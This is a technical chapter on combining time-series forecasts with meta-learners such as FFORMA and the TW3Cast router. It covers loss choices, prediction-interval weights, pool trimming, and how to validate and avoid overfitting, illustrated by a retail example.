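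The usual problem is that the loss, which is an upper bound on the combined forecast's error, is far above that error. For the product with actual sales of 18 and 20, model A forecast 17 and 18 (MASE 0.75) and model B forecast 21 and 21 (MASE 1.00). With equal weights the loss is 0.875, but the combined forecasts of 19 and 19.5 have a MASE of only 0.375, because A was too low and B too high, so their errors partly cancel. Minimising the loss would put all the weight on A and double the error to 0.75.

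The published *FFORMA* paper states the goal as minimising the loss of the weighted combination. Li and colleagues write out the objective the method actually minimises, the weighted sum of the models' individual losses. The two objectives are the same only when the candidates' errors never offset each other, and offsetting errors are the main reason to combine forecasts.

### Scoring the combined forecast directly

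A meta-learner can keep the softmax and replace the loss by the error of the combined forecast c. With squared errors, the gradient is

gᵢ = 2wᵢ × sum over the horizon of (c − y)(fᵢ − c)

where y is the actual value and fᵢ the forecast of model i. A model now gains weight if its forecasts would pull the combination towards the actual values, even if its own error is large.

The difference appears when the combination also includes the naive forecast, which is 16 for both weeks, along with models A and B. With equal weights, the combined forecasts are 18, which is exactly right for the first week, and 18.33, which is 1.67 too low for the second.

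| | Model A | Model B | Naive |
|---|---|---|---|
| MASE | 0.75 | 1.00 | 1.50 |
| FFORMA gradient | −0.11 | −0.03 | 0.14 |
| Gradient of the combined squared error | 0.37 | −2.96 | 2.59 |

FFORMA's loss raises A's score the most because A is the most accurate model. The direct loss raises B's score and lowers A's, because only B can lift the forecast for the second week. (The two rows have different units, so only their signs and order are comparable.)

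The direct loss correctly scores the combination for these two weeks, but how well the same combination does in the next two depends on whether B is again too high when A is too low. One holdout per series provides little evidence of that, so training on the direct loss can fit noise from chance cancellation that would not affect FFORMA's loss. The direct loss also requires keeping all the forecasts in the training table, along with the errors.

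The M4 package offers both kinds of loss. Its documentation page *metatemp_train* lists one objective called "select" and three whose names begin with "combi" and refer to absolute or squared errors. The M4 entry used the selection loss.

Ankile and Krange (2022), in *Deep Learning and Linear Programming for Automated Ensemble Forecasting and Interpretation*, trained a neural network with the OWA of the combined forecast as the loss. On M4, their method, DONUT, had an OWA of 0.830, against 0.838 for FFORMA. The 1% improvement may not come from the loss, since DONUT also uses 14 candidate models instead of FFORMA's nine and adds features that a neural network extracts from the series.

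Ankile and Krange also used the outcomes to calculate how much accuracy is lost by selecting one model instead of combining several. For a single series, linear programming can find the exact weights that minimise the combination's absolute error. With FFORMA's pool, the best single model for each M4 series gave an average MASE of 1.053, and the best weights gave 0.944, about 10% less. On 34% of the series, the best weights put everything on one model. Neither MASE is achievable in practice, and the gap between them probably overstates what better weights could gain, because a yearly series has only six outcomes and nine adjustable weights can fit much of their noise.

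### Reading the toy run

The example that Montero-Manso published with the package uses only 15 M4 series for training and ten others for testing, because computing the forecasts takes a long time. It is useful for learning to read the output. The scores are values of the package's variant of OWA, averaged over the ten test series.

| Forecast | Score |
|---|---|
| Oracle (best model for each series, chosen in hindsight) | 0.472 |
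| Best single model for all ten series, chosen in hindsight | 0.634 |
| Learned weights | 0.764 |
| Equal weights | 0.775 |
| Model with the highest learned weight | 0.814 |
| Average of the nine models' own scores | 0.881 |

The output also gives a classification error of 1, so the model with the highest weight was not the best one for any of the ten series. This is only weak evidence of failure, because picking among nine models at random would also miss all ten about 31% of the time. As in the comparison of classifiers and error predictors, the hit rate is a poor guide to the size of the errors.

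The last row of the table shows what FFORMA's loss would be on these series with equal weights. The equal-weight forecasts scored 0.775, about 0.11 lower, because some of the errors cancelled out when the forecasts were averaged. Learned weights improved on equal weights by only 0.011, a tenth as much. On ten series, this difference is no evidence that the learning worked.

The best single model beat both averages by a wide margin. With nine models and ten series, one model is likely to look very good by luck, and the forecaster would have had to know which one in advance. Still, a gap of 0.13 is a reason to report the best single model along with equal weights, ideally one chosen on earlier data.

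Montero-Manso prints the weights for six of the test series. Exponential smoothing and Theta together get between 80% and 94% of the weight each time, but Theta alone gets 26% on one series and 85% on another. The weights of the other seven models are in the same proportions on all six series. ARIMA, for example, always gets 1.31 times the weight of the naive method. The features therefore affected only the scores of exponential smoothing and Theta.

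XGBoost's defaults probably explain this. It makes a split only if the second derivatives on each side add up to at least 1, so the two sides together need at least 2. For a model with a weight of one ninth and an error near 1, the second derivative is at most about 0.1 per series, so 15 series add up to at most about 1.5. A model's second derivatives become large enough only after it has gained a good deal of weight. A forecaster who trains FFORMA on a small collection could therefore get weights that hardly depend on the features, and can check for this by seeing whether the ratios between weights are constant across series.

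### Weights for prediction intervals

A retailer deciding how much safety stock to hold also needs a range of likely sales. A 95% prediction interval should contain the actual value 95% of the time. M4 scored intervals by the mean scaled interval score, MSIS, which averages over the horizon

(upper bound − lower bound) + (2 ÷ α) × (distance by which the actual value falls outside)

and divides the result by the denominator of MASE. For a 95% interval, α is 0.05, so each unit outside costs as much as 40 units of width. In the example with actual sales of 18 and 20 and a denominator of 2, an interval from 15 to 19 in both weeks scores (4 + 4 + 40) ÷ 2 ÷ 2 = 12. A much wider interval, from 14 to 22, contains both values and scores 4.

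FFORMA's interval weights do not depend on the features. Montero-Manso took the half-widths of the 95% intervals of Theta, naive and seasonal naive, multiplied each by a weight, then added the sum to the combined forecast for the upper bound and subtracted it for the lower. Each step ahead has its own three weights, which are the same for all series and were chosen to minimise MSIS on the training table. The point forecasts used to choose them came from a meta-learner trained on other series, so that the intervals would not be too narrow.

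Li and colleagues and Wang, Kang and colleagues (2019), in *The uncertainty estimation of feature-based forecast combinations*, both describe these intervals as an equally weighted combination, but the weights that come with the package are far from equal. One step ahead, Theta's half-width gets a weight of 1.20 and the others get nearly zero. Theta's weight rises to 2.21 at step five, then falls to 2.01 at step six and 1.55 at step seven. The larger drop comes at step seven, when yearly series leave the calculation because their horizon is six. Yearly series apparently need much wider intervals than the other series, but all frequencies share one weight at each step.

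Wang and colleagues make the weights depend on the features. They use FFORMA's pool without the neural network and a reference set of 80,000 simulated yearly, quarterly and monthly series. For each of the eight models, they fit a regression that predicts the logarithm of its MSIS as a sum of smooth curves, one per feature. The curves are easy to inspect and show that stronger autocorrelation improves the intervals of all eight models in much the same way, so it helps little in choosing among them. Strong seasonality favours ARIMA, exponential smoothing and TBATS over the rest.

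For a new series, the regressions predict eight scores, and a softmax turns them into weights:

weight of model j is proportional to exp((μ − predicted log MSIS of j) ÷ σ)

Here μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the eight predictions for that series. As a side effect of dividing by σ, predictions that differ by 1% get the same weights as predictions ten times as far apart in the same pattern. The division also limits any one model to about three quarters of the weight, however much better it is predicted to be.

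A trimming step then drops every model whose weight is below a fixed fraction of the largest weight. On the simulated series, a fraction of 0.2 worked best for weighted averages. Wang and colleagues give an example in which ARIMA and exponential smoothing get 0.30 each, TBATS 0.20, Theta 0.07, drift 0.06, and the other three models 0.03 or less. The cut-off is 0.2 × 0.30 = 0.06, so five models stay, and their weights are scaled up to add to one. The point forecast is the midpoint of the combined interval.

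The results are for the yearly, quarterly and monthly series of M4.

| Method | MSIS, 95% intervals | MASE |
|---|---|---|
| Best single model | 15.03 | 1.600 |
| Equal weights, all eight models | 16.16 | 1.703 |
| Equal weights after trimming | 14.29 | 1.486 |
| Learned weights after trimming | 14.26 | 1.478 |
| Learned weights, all eight models | 14.16 | 1.482 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that trimming significantly improves on weighting all eight models. This holds for the average rank across series, but trimming makes the average MSIS slightly worse. The last three rows differ little. The larger gain comes from moving away from equal weights on all eight models, mainly because one of them is bad. The method that fits an autoregression after removing the seasonal pattern had a MASE of 10.39 on yearly series, while every other model was below 4. A forecaster could have noticed this on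 earlier data and dropped the model without a meta-learner.

FFORMA's cruder intervals had an overall MSIS of 13.40, better than any version in the table. They scored worse on quarterly and monthly series but much better on yearly ones, with 27.5 against 32.2 for learned weights on all eight models. The share of yearly outcomes that fell inside the 95% intervals was 1.4 percentage points off target for FFORMA and 11.5 points off for the feature-based weights. An average of intervals cannot be wider than the widest of them, so if all the candidates' intervals are too narrow, weights that add up to one cannot widen them enough, whereas FFORMA's interval weights can add up to 2. Wang and colleagues also note that they had access to the test data, which the competitors did not, so the comparison, if anything, favors their method.

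### Choosing the pool

FFORMA never drops a model, because a softmax weight is never exactly zero. Even a small weight on a very bad model can make the combined forecast worse. The white noise model in the FFORMS pool had a weekly MASE of 49.91, so a 1% weight on it could add as much as 0.5 to the MASE of a combination. Removing such models before training is safer.

Li and colleagues describe a procedure called RAD, which trims a pool by robustness, accuracy and diversity. It works on forecasts for a validation period at the end of the known history:

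1. Remove models whose absolute errors vary far more than those of the rest. The limit is the upper quartile of the variances plus 1.5 times the distance between the quartiles.
2. For the remaining M models, calculate the average MSE minus κ times the sum of Divᵢⱼ over all pairs divided by M². Divᵢⱼ is again the mean squared difference between two models' forecasts, and κ is a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much diversity counts.
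3. Remove the model whose removal lowers this criterion the most, and repeat until the improvement is no longer significant or two models are left.

The criterion equals the mean squared error of the equal-weight combination when κ = 1 and the average accuracy of the members when κ = 0. Models A and B and the naive forecast have MSEs of 2.5, 5 and 10, and the criterion with κ = 1 is 1.39.

| Model removed | Criterion, κ = 1 | Criterion, κ = 0 |
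|---|---|---|
| None | 1.39 | 5.83 |
| Naive | 0.63 | 3.75 |
| Model A | 1.25 | 7.50 |
| Model B | 5.63 | 6.25 |

Both versions remove the naive forecast, but they differ on A, the most accurate model. With κ = 1, even removing A would improve slightly on keeping all three, because A and the naive forecast are both too low and only B can offset them. With only two validation weeks, this could easily be luck, and a κ below 1 limits its influence on the choice.

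Greedy procedures like this one make the single best change at each step, so they can miss a better pool that requires two changes at once. Ankile and Krange also built a pool greedily.

Some forecasters combine a few good models without estimating weights. Petropoulos and Svetunkov's *A Simple Combination of Univariate Models* describes an M4 entry that takes the median of the forecasts from four models: exponential smoothing, complex exponential smoothing, ARIMA and an optimised version of Theta. It also uses the median for the interval bounds. With four models, the median is the average of the two middle values, so one extreme forecast cannot ruin the result. The combination needs no training, so it has no error from estimating weights.

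The successor package, *FFORMA*, accepts any pool of models, as long as each is a function that takes a series and a horizon and returns forecasts. Changing the pool later takes a lot of computation because FFORMA learns a separate score for each model. A new model has to forecast the whole reference set, and the meta-learner has to train again, before that model can get any weight.

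## Validating a learner that sits on top of other models

FFORMA learns from data at two levels. Its nine candidate models fit each series separately, and its boosted trees then train on the candidates' errors. A model at either level can look far more accurate on its training data than it will be in use, so models at both levels need testing on data they were not trained on.

At the lower level, a model can fit the history perfectly and still forecast badly. One product sold 20, 25, 24, 28, 26, 29 and 32 thousand units in its first seven years. A polynomial of degree six passes through all seven points, so no other model can fit the history better. It forecasts sales of −106 thousand for year 8, when actual sales were 33 thousand. Temporal holdout exposes the problem because the polynomial has to forecast years it was not fitted to.

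At the upper level, a decision tree that keeps splitting until each leaf holds one series will pick the best model for every series in its training table, even if the features are random numbers. Temporal holdout makes the errors in that table fair measures of the candidate models, but it doesn't prevent the tree from overfitting to them. Testing whether the tree chooses well requires rows left out of its training.

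A candidate model that trains on many series at once, as neural networks usually do, can be tested on data it has already seen. Suppose a retailer trains a network on all sales up to day 1,941 and then scores its forecasts from an origin of day 1,913. The network has already trained on the 28 days it has to forecast. It will look too accurate next to ARIMA, which the software refits at each origin, and the meta-learner will give it too much weight. To prevent this, the retailer has to retrain the network for each origin used to train the meta-learner, using only data up to that origin.

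### Four kinds of new case

How well a meta-learner does on left-out rows depends on how those rows differ from the training rows. For a retailer, four kinds of new case matter:

- **A later period of the same series.** The retailer forecasts next month's sales of products it already sells.
- **A new series from the same collection.** The retailer launches a product.
- **A new collection.** The retailer buys a chain in another country and wants to use its meta-learner there.
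- **A new candidate model.** Somebody releases a better pretrained forecaster, and the retailer wants to add it to the pool.

Real cases often combine several of these. A product launched next month is both a new series and a later period.

Most meta-learners, including FFORMA, must be retrained to handle a new candidate model. One way to avoid this is to describe the candidate models by features, as well as the series. The random forest in *Two-Step Meta-Learning for Time-Series Forecasting Ensemble* does this in part. It predicts the rank of each of 22 methods from the features of the series, the method's name, and three yes-or-no indicators for properties such as whether the method models seasonality. The forest could not use a new method's name, but it could use the indicators. Three indicators can distinguish only eight types of method, though, so the predicted rank would be crude. The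 other way is to choose by recent forecast errors alone, measured identically for every model, so that a new model needs only a backtest.

### Out-of-bag predictions

Random forests come with a built-in test on left-out rows. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, which draws n rows with replacement from the n rows of the training table. Some rows come up several times and others never. The chance that all n draws miss a given row is

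(1 − 1/n)ⁿ ≈ 1/e = 0.368

so each tree trains on about 63.2% of the rows and misses about 36.8%, the shares that *ggRandomForests* (2016) also gives. In a forest of 500 trees, about 184 trees did not train on a given row, give or take about 11. The out-of-bag prediction for that row is the vote or average of those trees alone. Breiman, in *Random Forests*, uses the resulting error to guide the choice of how many features each split should consider.

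With many trees, the out-of-bag error is almost equal to the error from leave-one-out cross-validation, according to *Confidence Intervals for the Generalisation Error of Random Forests* (2022). Leave-one-out cross-validation trains on all rows but one, tests on that row, and repeats this for every row. According to *Understanding Random Forests* (2014), out-of-bag estimates are as good as or better than those from K-fold cross-validation, and they need one forest instead of K. The forest should not be too small, because with ten trees, each row gets out-of-bag predictions from fewer than four trees on average, and about 1% of rows get none.

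A forecaster who uses a random forest to select models should score its out-of-bag choices by the MASE of the chosen models, not by the share of correct choices. Boosted trees like FFORMA's have no clean equivalent of out-of-bag scoring, because each tree corrects the ones before it, and a series left out of one tree was almost certainly used to fit an earlier one.

If each series has one row in the training table, the out-of-bag error estimates how well the forest does on a new series from the same collection. It does not estimate accuracy on later outcomes, because the trees are trained and tested on outcomes from the same period. Three common ways of building the table make even the estimate for new series too optimistic.

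**Several origins from one series.** Suppose each product has k rows, one per forecast origin. A tree that misses one of these rows also misses the other k − 1 with a probability of about 0.368 to the power k − 1. With three origins, that is 14%. With 18, as in the table that Inácio and colleagues built from M3, it is about one in 24 million, so practically all of the 184 trees that missed a row trained on the same product at other origins, with nearly the same features. They can predict the missed row well by storing which model suits that product, which doesn't help with products they haven't trained on.

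Hu and Szymczak (2022), in *A review on longitudinal data analysis with random forest in precision medicine*, describe the same problem with repeated measurements of one patient. The most directly applicable remedy is to draw whole patients, here whole series, with all their rows. Each tree then misses about 36.8% of the series, and about 184 trees can still test each one. A variant by Adler and colleagues, which draws series first and then one random row from each, gave the best predictions in their simulations, though Hu and Szymczak caution that other settings may favour other methods. A forecaster can also average the rows of each series into one. This works for errors but not for class labels such as "drift" and "ARIMA", which have no average.

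*Two-Step Meta-Learning* uses out-of-bag error to tune the leaf size and the number of features per split. Each half of its data has about 46,400 combinations of series, horizon and origin from about 6,280 series. With 22 methods to rank, that makes roughly 160 rows per series. Rows from the same series can fall both inside and outside a tree's bootstrap sample, so the out-of-bag error will favour small leaves that fit individual series. The published accuracy comes from the other half of the series, so this leak does not inflate it, but better tuning might have improved it.

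If a real series in a reference set like that of FFORMS has ten simulated copies, nearly every tree that did not train on the original trained on some of the copies, so each tree's sample should include or exclude the original and its copies together. When simulated rows outnumber real ones, the out-of-bag error mostly measures the forest's performance on simulated data, so the forecaster should calculate it on the real rows alone.

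Products in one chain share holidays, weather, price rises and strikes. Suppose sales fell across the shops in the 28 days the retailer held out. The drift method would do badly on almost every growing product, and the forest would learn to avoid it. The out-of-bag error would make this choice look right, because the test rows come from the same 28 days. Sampling whole series instead of individual rows does not help, since the shock affected all of them.

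A simple model shows how much this matters. Let the difference in error between two candidate models, for one product in one period, be the sum of a true average difference, a shock common to all products with standard deviation σᵤ, and product-specific noise with standard deviation σₑ. With n products and T periods, the standard error of the estimated average difference is

√(σᵤ² ÷ T + σₑ² ÷ (nT))

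Suppose σᵤ is 0.05, σₑ is 0.5, and n is 30,490, the number of Walmart's product-store series. With one period, the standard error is 0.05. A forecaster who treats the series as independent will calculate 0.003 and be far too confident in a difference of 0.02. Adding more series cannot reduce the standard error below 0.05, but using 13 periods reduces it to 0.014.

### Choosing which rows to leave out

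Cross-validation over series splits the series into, say, five groups called folds. The meta-learner trains on four folds and forecasts the fifth, and each fold takes its turn. As long as all the rows of a series stay in one fold, this tests the same kind of newness as out-of-bag prediction with whole series, and it works for any learner. Other ways of leaving out rows test other kinds:

| What the forecaster leaves out | Later period | New series | New collection |
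|---|---|---|---|
| Whole series, out-of-bag or in folds | No | Yes | No |
| Whole datasets, in folds | No | Yes | Yes |
| Later origins (rolling) | Yes | No | No |
| Later origins of left-out series | Yes | Yes | No |

*Two-Step Meta-Learning* held out whole series. It divided 12,561 M4 series into two halves before cutting them into several origins and horizons, so no series appears in both halves. It also balanced the halves so that each covered the whole range of features. Its combined forecasts had an average sMAPE of 9.21%, against 11.05% for Theta. These figures estimate accuracy on new series that closely resemble the old ones, because balancing makes the halves more alike than random halves would be.

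Folds of whole datasets give a harder test, but how hard depends on what counts as a dataset. TimeRouter's folds keep each GIFT-Eval task together. The benchmark has about four tasks per dataset, which differ only in frequency or horizon, so short and long forecasts of the same electricity data can fall into different folds. Keeping all of a dataset's tasks together would better imitate a new collection, but the estimate would be noisier because the benchmark has only 23 datasets to leave out.

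To imitate the passage of time, rolling-origin validation trains the meta-learner on rows from early origins, tests its forecasts at a later one, and then retrains it with the new outcomes added. The outcomes of every training row must be known by the test origin. With a 28-day horizon, a row with its origin at day 1,900 needs sales up to day 1,928, so it cannot be used to train a meta-learner for a test at day 1,913. Splitting rows into random folds breaks this rule because the meta-learner can then train on outcomes from after the test origin, including any shocks in them.

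Meta-learners also have hyperparameters, which are settings fixed before training, such as the depth of the trees. If the forecaster tries many settings and keeps the one with the lowest validation error, that error will be too low, because the winner was partly lucky. Nested validation avoids this by choosing the settings and scoring them on different data. An outer loop holds out some series or periods, and an inner loop splits the remaining rows to choose the settings. The forecaster then scores the choice on the held-out rows. Five outer and five inner folds multiply the number of meta-learner fits by 25. This is usually practical, because the candidate models' forecasts take most of the computation and can be reused, except that candidates trained on many series at once need refitting for each fold.

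### FFORMA's search and what M4 tested

Montero-Manso chose FFORMA's settings by Bayesian optimisation, which uses the scores of earlier trials to decide which settings to try next. The published script runs 150 trials after six starting points, one fixed and five random.

| Setting | Range searched | Fixed starting point | M4 entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum depth of a tree | 6 to 14 | 10 | 14 |
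| Step size | 0.001 to 1 | 0.4 | 0.58 |
| Share of series per tree | 0.5 to 1 | 0.9 | 0.92 |
| Share of features per tree | 0.5 to 1 | 0.6 | 0.77 |
| Number of rounds | 1 to 250 | 200 | 94 |

Montero-Manso reports choosing the settings in the last column because they were less prone to overfitting, although their score was very slightly worse than the best. The small number of rounds fits that reasoning. The depth does not obviously fit it, since 14 was the maximum the search allowed, and even deeper trees might have scored better. The published script takes the trial with the lowest score, so someone who runs it may end up with different settings.

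The description and the code also differ on validation. Montero-Manso describes 10-fold cross-validation, but the search function in the package's *R/hyperparam.R* divides the series into five folds and scores only the first. With all of M4, each trial would train on 80,000 series and test on the other 20,000. The entry may have used an earlier version of the code. Because every trial is tested on the same 20,000 series, a single split still compares them fairly precisely, but the search can choose a setting that happens to suit those series.

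The hyperparameter search scores each setting by the OWA of the combined forecast, which partly makes up for the flaw in FFORMA's training loss. Choosing the step size and number of rounds by this score in effect tunes the overall amount of blending, but it cannot tune the blending for each series separately.

The search for FFORMA's settings tested it on new series over the same period. M4 was an outer test because the settings were final before the outcomes became public, but it covered only later periods of the 100,000 series on which Montero-Manso had trained the meta-learner.

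This could matter a lot for trees of depth 14. Such a tree can have up to 16,384 leaves, or about six series per leaf if all the leaves are used. Most features of a series hardly change over one horizon, so the series will often reach the same leaves at the second origin as at the first. Its weights can then depend heavily on which models did well on that same series at the first origin. An organisation that forecasts the same products every month also has this information and can reasonably use it, but the M4 results do not show how much of FFORMA's accuracy would remain on series without a row in the training table.

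The documentation of the successor package, *FFORMA*, describes its training as "crossvalidation by temporal holdout". Forecasting later periods of the training series estimates accuracy on those periods, not on new series. Montero-Manso's toy run did test on separate series, but it used only 15 series for training and 10 for testing.

A forecaster could run a larger version of that experiment by training FFORMA on a random half of the M4 series, forecasting the competition period for all 100,000, and comparing the gain over equal weights in the two halves. This would take little compute because Montero-Manso has published the required forecasts, errors and features as a data package, so nobody would have to repeat the 900,000 fits.

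The weights for the M4 entry's prediction intervals add a third level. Here too the published script departs from Montero-Manso's description. It chooses these weights with the meta-learner trained on all the series instead of one trained on other series. That meta-learner's errors on its own training rows are too small, so the script would tend to produce intervals that are too narrow.

### TW3Cast: backtesting the selection rule

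Forecasters who choose models by backtest also have to decide how far ahead a winner must be, and whether to use the winner or an average when the result is close. *TW3Cast* (Thierry and Rochet, September 2026) tests these choices too. Its router covers GIFT-Eval's 97 combinations of dataset, frequency and horizon, and uses no features. A fixed table lists which pretrained models to use for each combination, and when it lists several, their forecasts get equal weights.

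The pool has six public models, including Chronos-2 and Toto, and 43 specialists. Thierry and Rochet made the specialists by further training Chronos-2, Toto and TiRex on particular datasets. They fill in the table in three steps.

1. They cut 100 to 600 backtest windows per combination from the end of the benchmark's training data. Every candidate forecasts these windows and gets two scores, MASE and a measure of how accurate its whole forecast distribution is.
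2. The public models compete in what Thierry and Rochet call a tournament. If the leaders are within 3% of each other, the distribution score decides. If an average of the two largest models comes within 5% of the winner, the average replaces it. A candidate that trained on the series in question has to beat the others by 12%, because its backtest score is too good.
3. A specialist takes the tournament's place if it beats the tournament winner on the same windows.

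In the resulting table, 16 combinations use a single specialist, 32 use an average that includes a specialist, 22 use an average of public models, and 27 keep the tournament. For those 27, TW3Cast also checks the model's earlier errors in the same series for each forecast window, and switches models if the evidence is strong.

To set thresholds such as the 12%, 5% and 3%, Thierry and Rochet applied the selection rule to the older backtest windows and scored its choices on the recent ones. They repeated this over hundreds of draws, without using the benchmark's test data, and call the procedure a temporal meta-backtest. For example, if one model leads by 2% on the older windows, a rule that always picks the winner uses that model, while a rule with a 5% threshold may use the average. Comparing the two choices on the recent windows shows which rule did better.

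The draws all come from the same windows, so they cover far fewer independent periods than there are draws. The method also assumes that the near future resembles the recent past. Thierry and Rochet point out that an abrupt change between the training and test data would invalidate both the backtest and the meta-backtest. The thresholds depend on the mix of datasets in GIFT-Eval, so 12% may not be right for a retailer's own sales.

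The results are mean ranks. For each combination, Thierry and Rochet ranked TW3Cast and the 129 public entries by MASE, with 1 as the best, and then averaged the ranks over the combinations. The last column can be calculated from the other two.

| Forecaster | All 97 | The 27 that use the tournament | The other 70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toto, the best public model in the pool | 33.8 | 28.1 | 36.0 |
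| Tournament for every combination | 38.0 | 19.8 | 45.0 |
| Full router | 19.4 | 19.7 | 19.3 |

Choosing a model by backtest for every combination did worse than always using Toto. The backtest is still useful, because on the 27 combinations where the router relies on the tournament, the tournament clearly beat Toto. The router's advantage comes from the other 70 combinations, where the specialists and averages beat the tournament 69 times.

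The median gain in those 70 cases was only 2.0% of MASE, but the mean rank improved from 45 to 19. Many entries are almost equally accurate, so a small gain overtakes dozens of them. A retailer would care about the 2% rather than the rank. It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the extra training, since 54 of the 70 combinations use averages and Thierry and Rochet do not report results for averages without specialists.

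They also compared the router with an oracle that picks the public model in the pool with the lowest test error for each combination. TW3Cast beat the oracle on 37 of the 97 combinations, which is possible because the oracle cannot use specialists or averages. It was better or at most 5% worse on 60 combinations, and more than 10% worse on 30. Part of the oracle's lead is luck that no backtest could predict. But losses above 10% on nearly a third of the combinations are large compared with a median gain of 2%, and they show that recent performance often doesn't predict which model will be best.

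On 14 September 2026, TW3Cast ranked third of 130 by MASE, behind two systems that their makers classify as agents. It ranked eighth on the accuracy of its forecast distributions. The test covers only later periods of known datasets. For a new collection, the retailer would have to build a new table from that collection's history. Adding a candidate model is easier, since a specialist takes minutes to train and enters the table if it wins the backtest. But each additional candidate tested on the same windows adds another chance of a lucky win.

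### A validation plan for a retailer

Suppose a retailer has data like Walmart's, with 3,049 products in ten stores and 1,941 days of sales. It wants 28-day forecasts from nine candidate models and has to decide whether an FFORMA-style meta-learner is worth using. To limit computing time, it validates on 600 randomly chosen products, which gives 6,000 series across the ten stores.

1. **Build the table.** Use 26 forecast origins, 28 days apart, from day 1,213 to day 1,913. They cover two years, so every season appears twice. At each origin, fit all nine models to earlier data only and record their forecasts, errors and features. That takes 6,000 × 9 × 26 = 1,404,000 fits. Check that each stored forecast belongs to the right window. Thierry and Rochet did this by correlating forecasts with actual values, and the check caught three real mix-ups.
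2. **Choose the settings on the older year.** Train the meta-learner on the first nine origins (days 1,213 to 1,437) and score it on the next four (days 1,465 to 1,549). Try about 20 settings, and score the combined forecast by RMSSE, since many products sell nothing on most days. Then fix the settings.
3. **Test on the newer year.** Divide the 600 products into five groups, keeping the ten stores of a product together. At each of the 13 origins from day 1,577 to day 1,913, train on four groups, using only rows whose outcomes have already arrived. Forecast all five groups, and repeat with each group left out in turn. This takes 65 fits of the meta-learner. The four training groups measure accuracy in a later period, and the group left out measures accuracy on products that are also new.
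4. **Compare with simple alternatives.** These are equal weights and the single model with the lowest average error so far. Choose that model again at each origin from earlier rows, so that it gets no more hindsight than the meta-learner.
5. **Calculate the uncertainty over periods.** Suppose the meta-learner's RMSSE is 0.020 lower than that of equal weights on average, and the gain varies between the 13 origins with a standard deviation of 0.030. The standard error is 0.030 ÷ √13 = 0.008, so the gain is about 2.4 standard errors from zero. If the retailer treated all 78,000 test rows as independent, with a standard deviation of 0.5, it would get 11 standard errors and be much too confident.
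6. **Decide separately for each use.** If the gain is 0.020 on familiar products and 0.002 on products left out of training, the retailer can use the meta-learner for its current range and equal weights for new launches.

To estimate how well the meta-learner would work in another country, the retailer could leave out all stores in one state at a time. The estimate is likely to be too optimistic, because the states share a company and a calendar. Applying the unchanged meta-learner to a different retailer's sales data would be a better test.

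If the retailer later wants to add a pretrained forecaster, it can add one column to the existing table. This takes 156,000 forecasts, or about three days at the 0.6 forecasts a second that Soni and colleagues measured for Chronos. The retailer then repeats steps 2 to 5 with ten models instead of nine. If its data are public, as Walmart's are, the new model may have trained on them, so only periods after the model's training data end are a fair test.

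Finally, the retailer trains the meta-learner on all 26 origins with the settings from step 2 and forecasts days 1,942 to 1,969. Once the actual sales for those days are known, they become a fourteenth test period.

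## How the meta-learner overfits

The retailer's meta-learner may beat equal weights by a wide margin on its training table but do no better than them when tested on the newer year. This can happen even if the code is correct, because the forecast errors in the table are partly due to chance, many rows repeat the same events, and a flexible learner can fit both.

### Lucky winners

A model's MASE over one 28-day window is its long-run average on that series plus luck. Suppose nine models are equally good and a forecaster scores each once, with independent normal noise of standard deviation s. On average, the best of the nine scores will look about 1.49s better than the models really are. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this bias the optimizer's curse in 2006. Their table, reproduced in Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2019), gives a bias of 0.56s for two models, 0.85s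 for three and 1.54s for ten.

If all nine models have a true MASE of 1.0 and s is 0.3, the apparent winner scores 0.55 on average, but picking it brings no improvement.

The bias is smaller in real pools because the models' scores are correlated. For example, most models miss together when sales suddenly drop. With a correlation of 0.8 between any two models, the bias is multiplied by √(1 − 0.8), which reduces it from 0.45 to 0.20. It also shrinks when the models' true errors differ, a conclusion that Smith and Winkler (2007) kept in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* after finding an error in their simulation.

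The noise also makes some labels wrong. With the same s and correlation, the difference between two models' scores has a standard deviation of 0.19. A model that is truly better by 0.05 then scores better only 60% of the time, so 40% of the labels are wrong. Averaging over similar series reduces the noise, but small groups leave much of it. FFORMA's deepest trees could have about six series per leaf. In a leaf of six, the best of nine equally good models would still look 0.08 better than it is, which is more than the gap of about 0.05 on M4 between FFORMS and always using Theta.

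Smith and Winkler propose a Bayesian correction, in which the forecaster combines each model's noisy score with a prior estimate and picks the model with the best combined estimate. Ben-Haim objects that the forecaster needs a source for the prior. A forecaster with thousands of series can use the reference set, taking each model's average error on similar series as its prior. In the earlier example of weighing backtests against features, a single backtest got a weight of 0.10, so an apparent lead of 0.45 over the prediction from the features would shrink to 0.045.

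### Rows that repeat one another

Ten thousand rows reduce noise as much as 10,000 independent rows only if they really are independent. If the difference in error between two candidates has a correlation of r between any two rows, then n rows are worth

effective number of rows = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

With r = 0.01, 10,000 rows are worth 99 independent rows, and adding more can never raise that above 1 ÷ r = 100. The shared shock in the last section's example corresponds to r = 0.0099, so the 30,490 product-store series were worth about 101. Correlations are higher among closely related series. If r is 0.3 between the ten stores that sell one product, those ten rows are worth 2.7, but a learner that requires at least ten rows per leaf would accept a leaf containing only them.

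Some daily series in the M4 competition are nearly copies of others. *Correlated daily time series and forecasting in the M4 competition* (Ingel, Shahroudi and colleagues, 2020) describes a competition entry that used this. It took the last 14 days of a daily series and searched all 4,227 daily series for a 14-day stretch with a correlation of at least 0.9999. If it found one, it rescaled the 14 days that followed the match and used them as the forecast. On the 518 series where the method applied, its MASE was 0.18, while even good methods averaged above 3 on daily data. The team's combination of five ordinary models had an OWA of 0.995 on daily data, hardly better than the naive forecast. Adding the method lowered the OWA to 0.903, though two bugs left the submitted version at 0.930.

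After the competition, Ingel and colleagues found 1,004 daily series, nearly a quarter of the total, whose recent history closely matched a long stretch of another series or, in 12 cases, an earlier part of the same series. In 23 of them, the matching stretches covered the same dates, so the data that followed the match in the other series came from the period to be forecast.

For a meta-learner, near-copies of a series are like two forecast origins from the same series, so they belong in the same fold. Assigning whole series to folds does not ensure this, so the forecaster has to search for near-copies before splitting the data.

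### Too many features, trees and trials

If the 7,000 features of a library like *hctsa* were independent noise, the strongest correlation between any of them and the target would still be nearly 0.4 on 100 independent series and about 0.04 on 10,000. The meta-learners that Li and colleagues list use between 9 and 127 features, which is modest for M4 but a lot for a reference set of 100 series.

Selecting features beforehand doesn't remove the problem if the forecaster uses all the series to select them. *Overfitting to Predictors and External Validation* warns that cross-validation cannot measure the effect of a selection made outside it. The noise features that survived happened to fit every fold, including the ones later used for testing. The forecaster has to repeat the selection inside each fold, using only that fold's training series.

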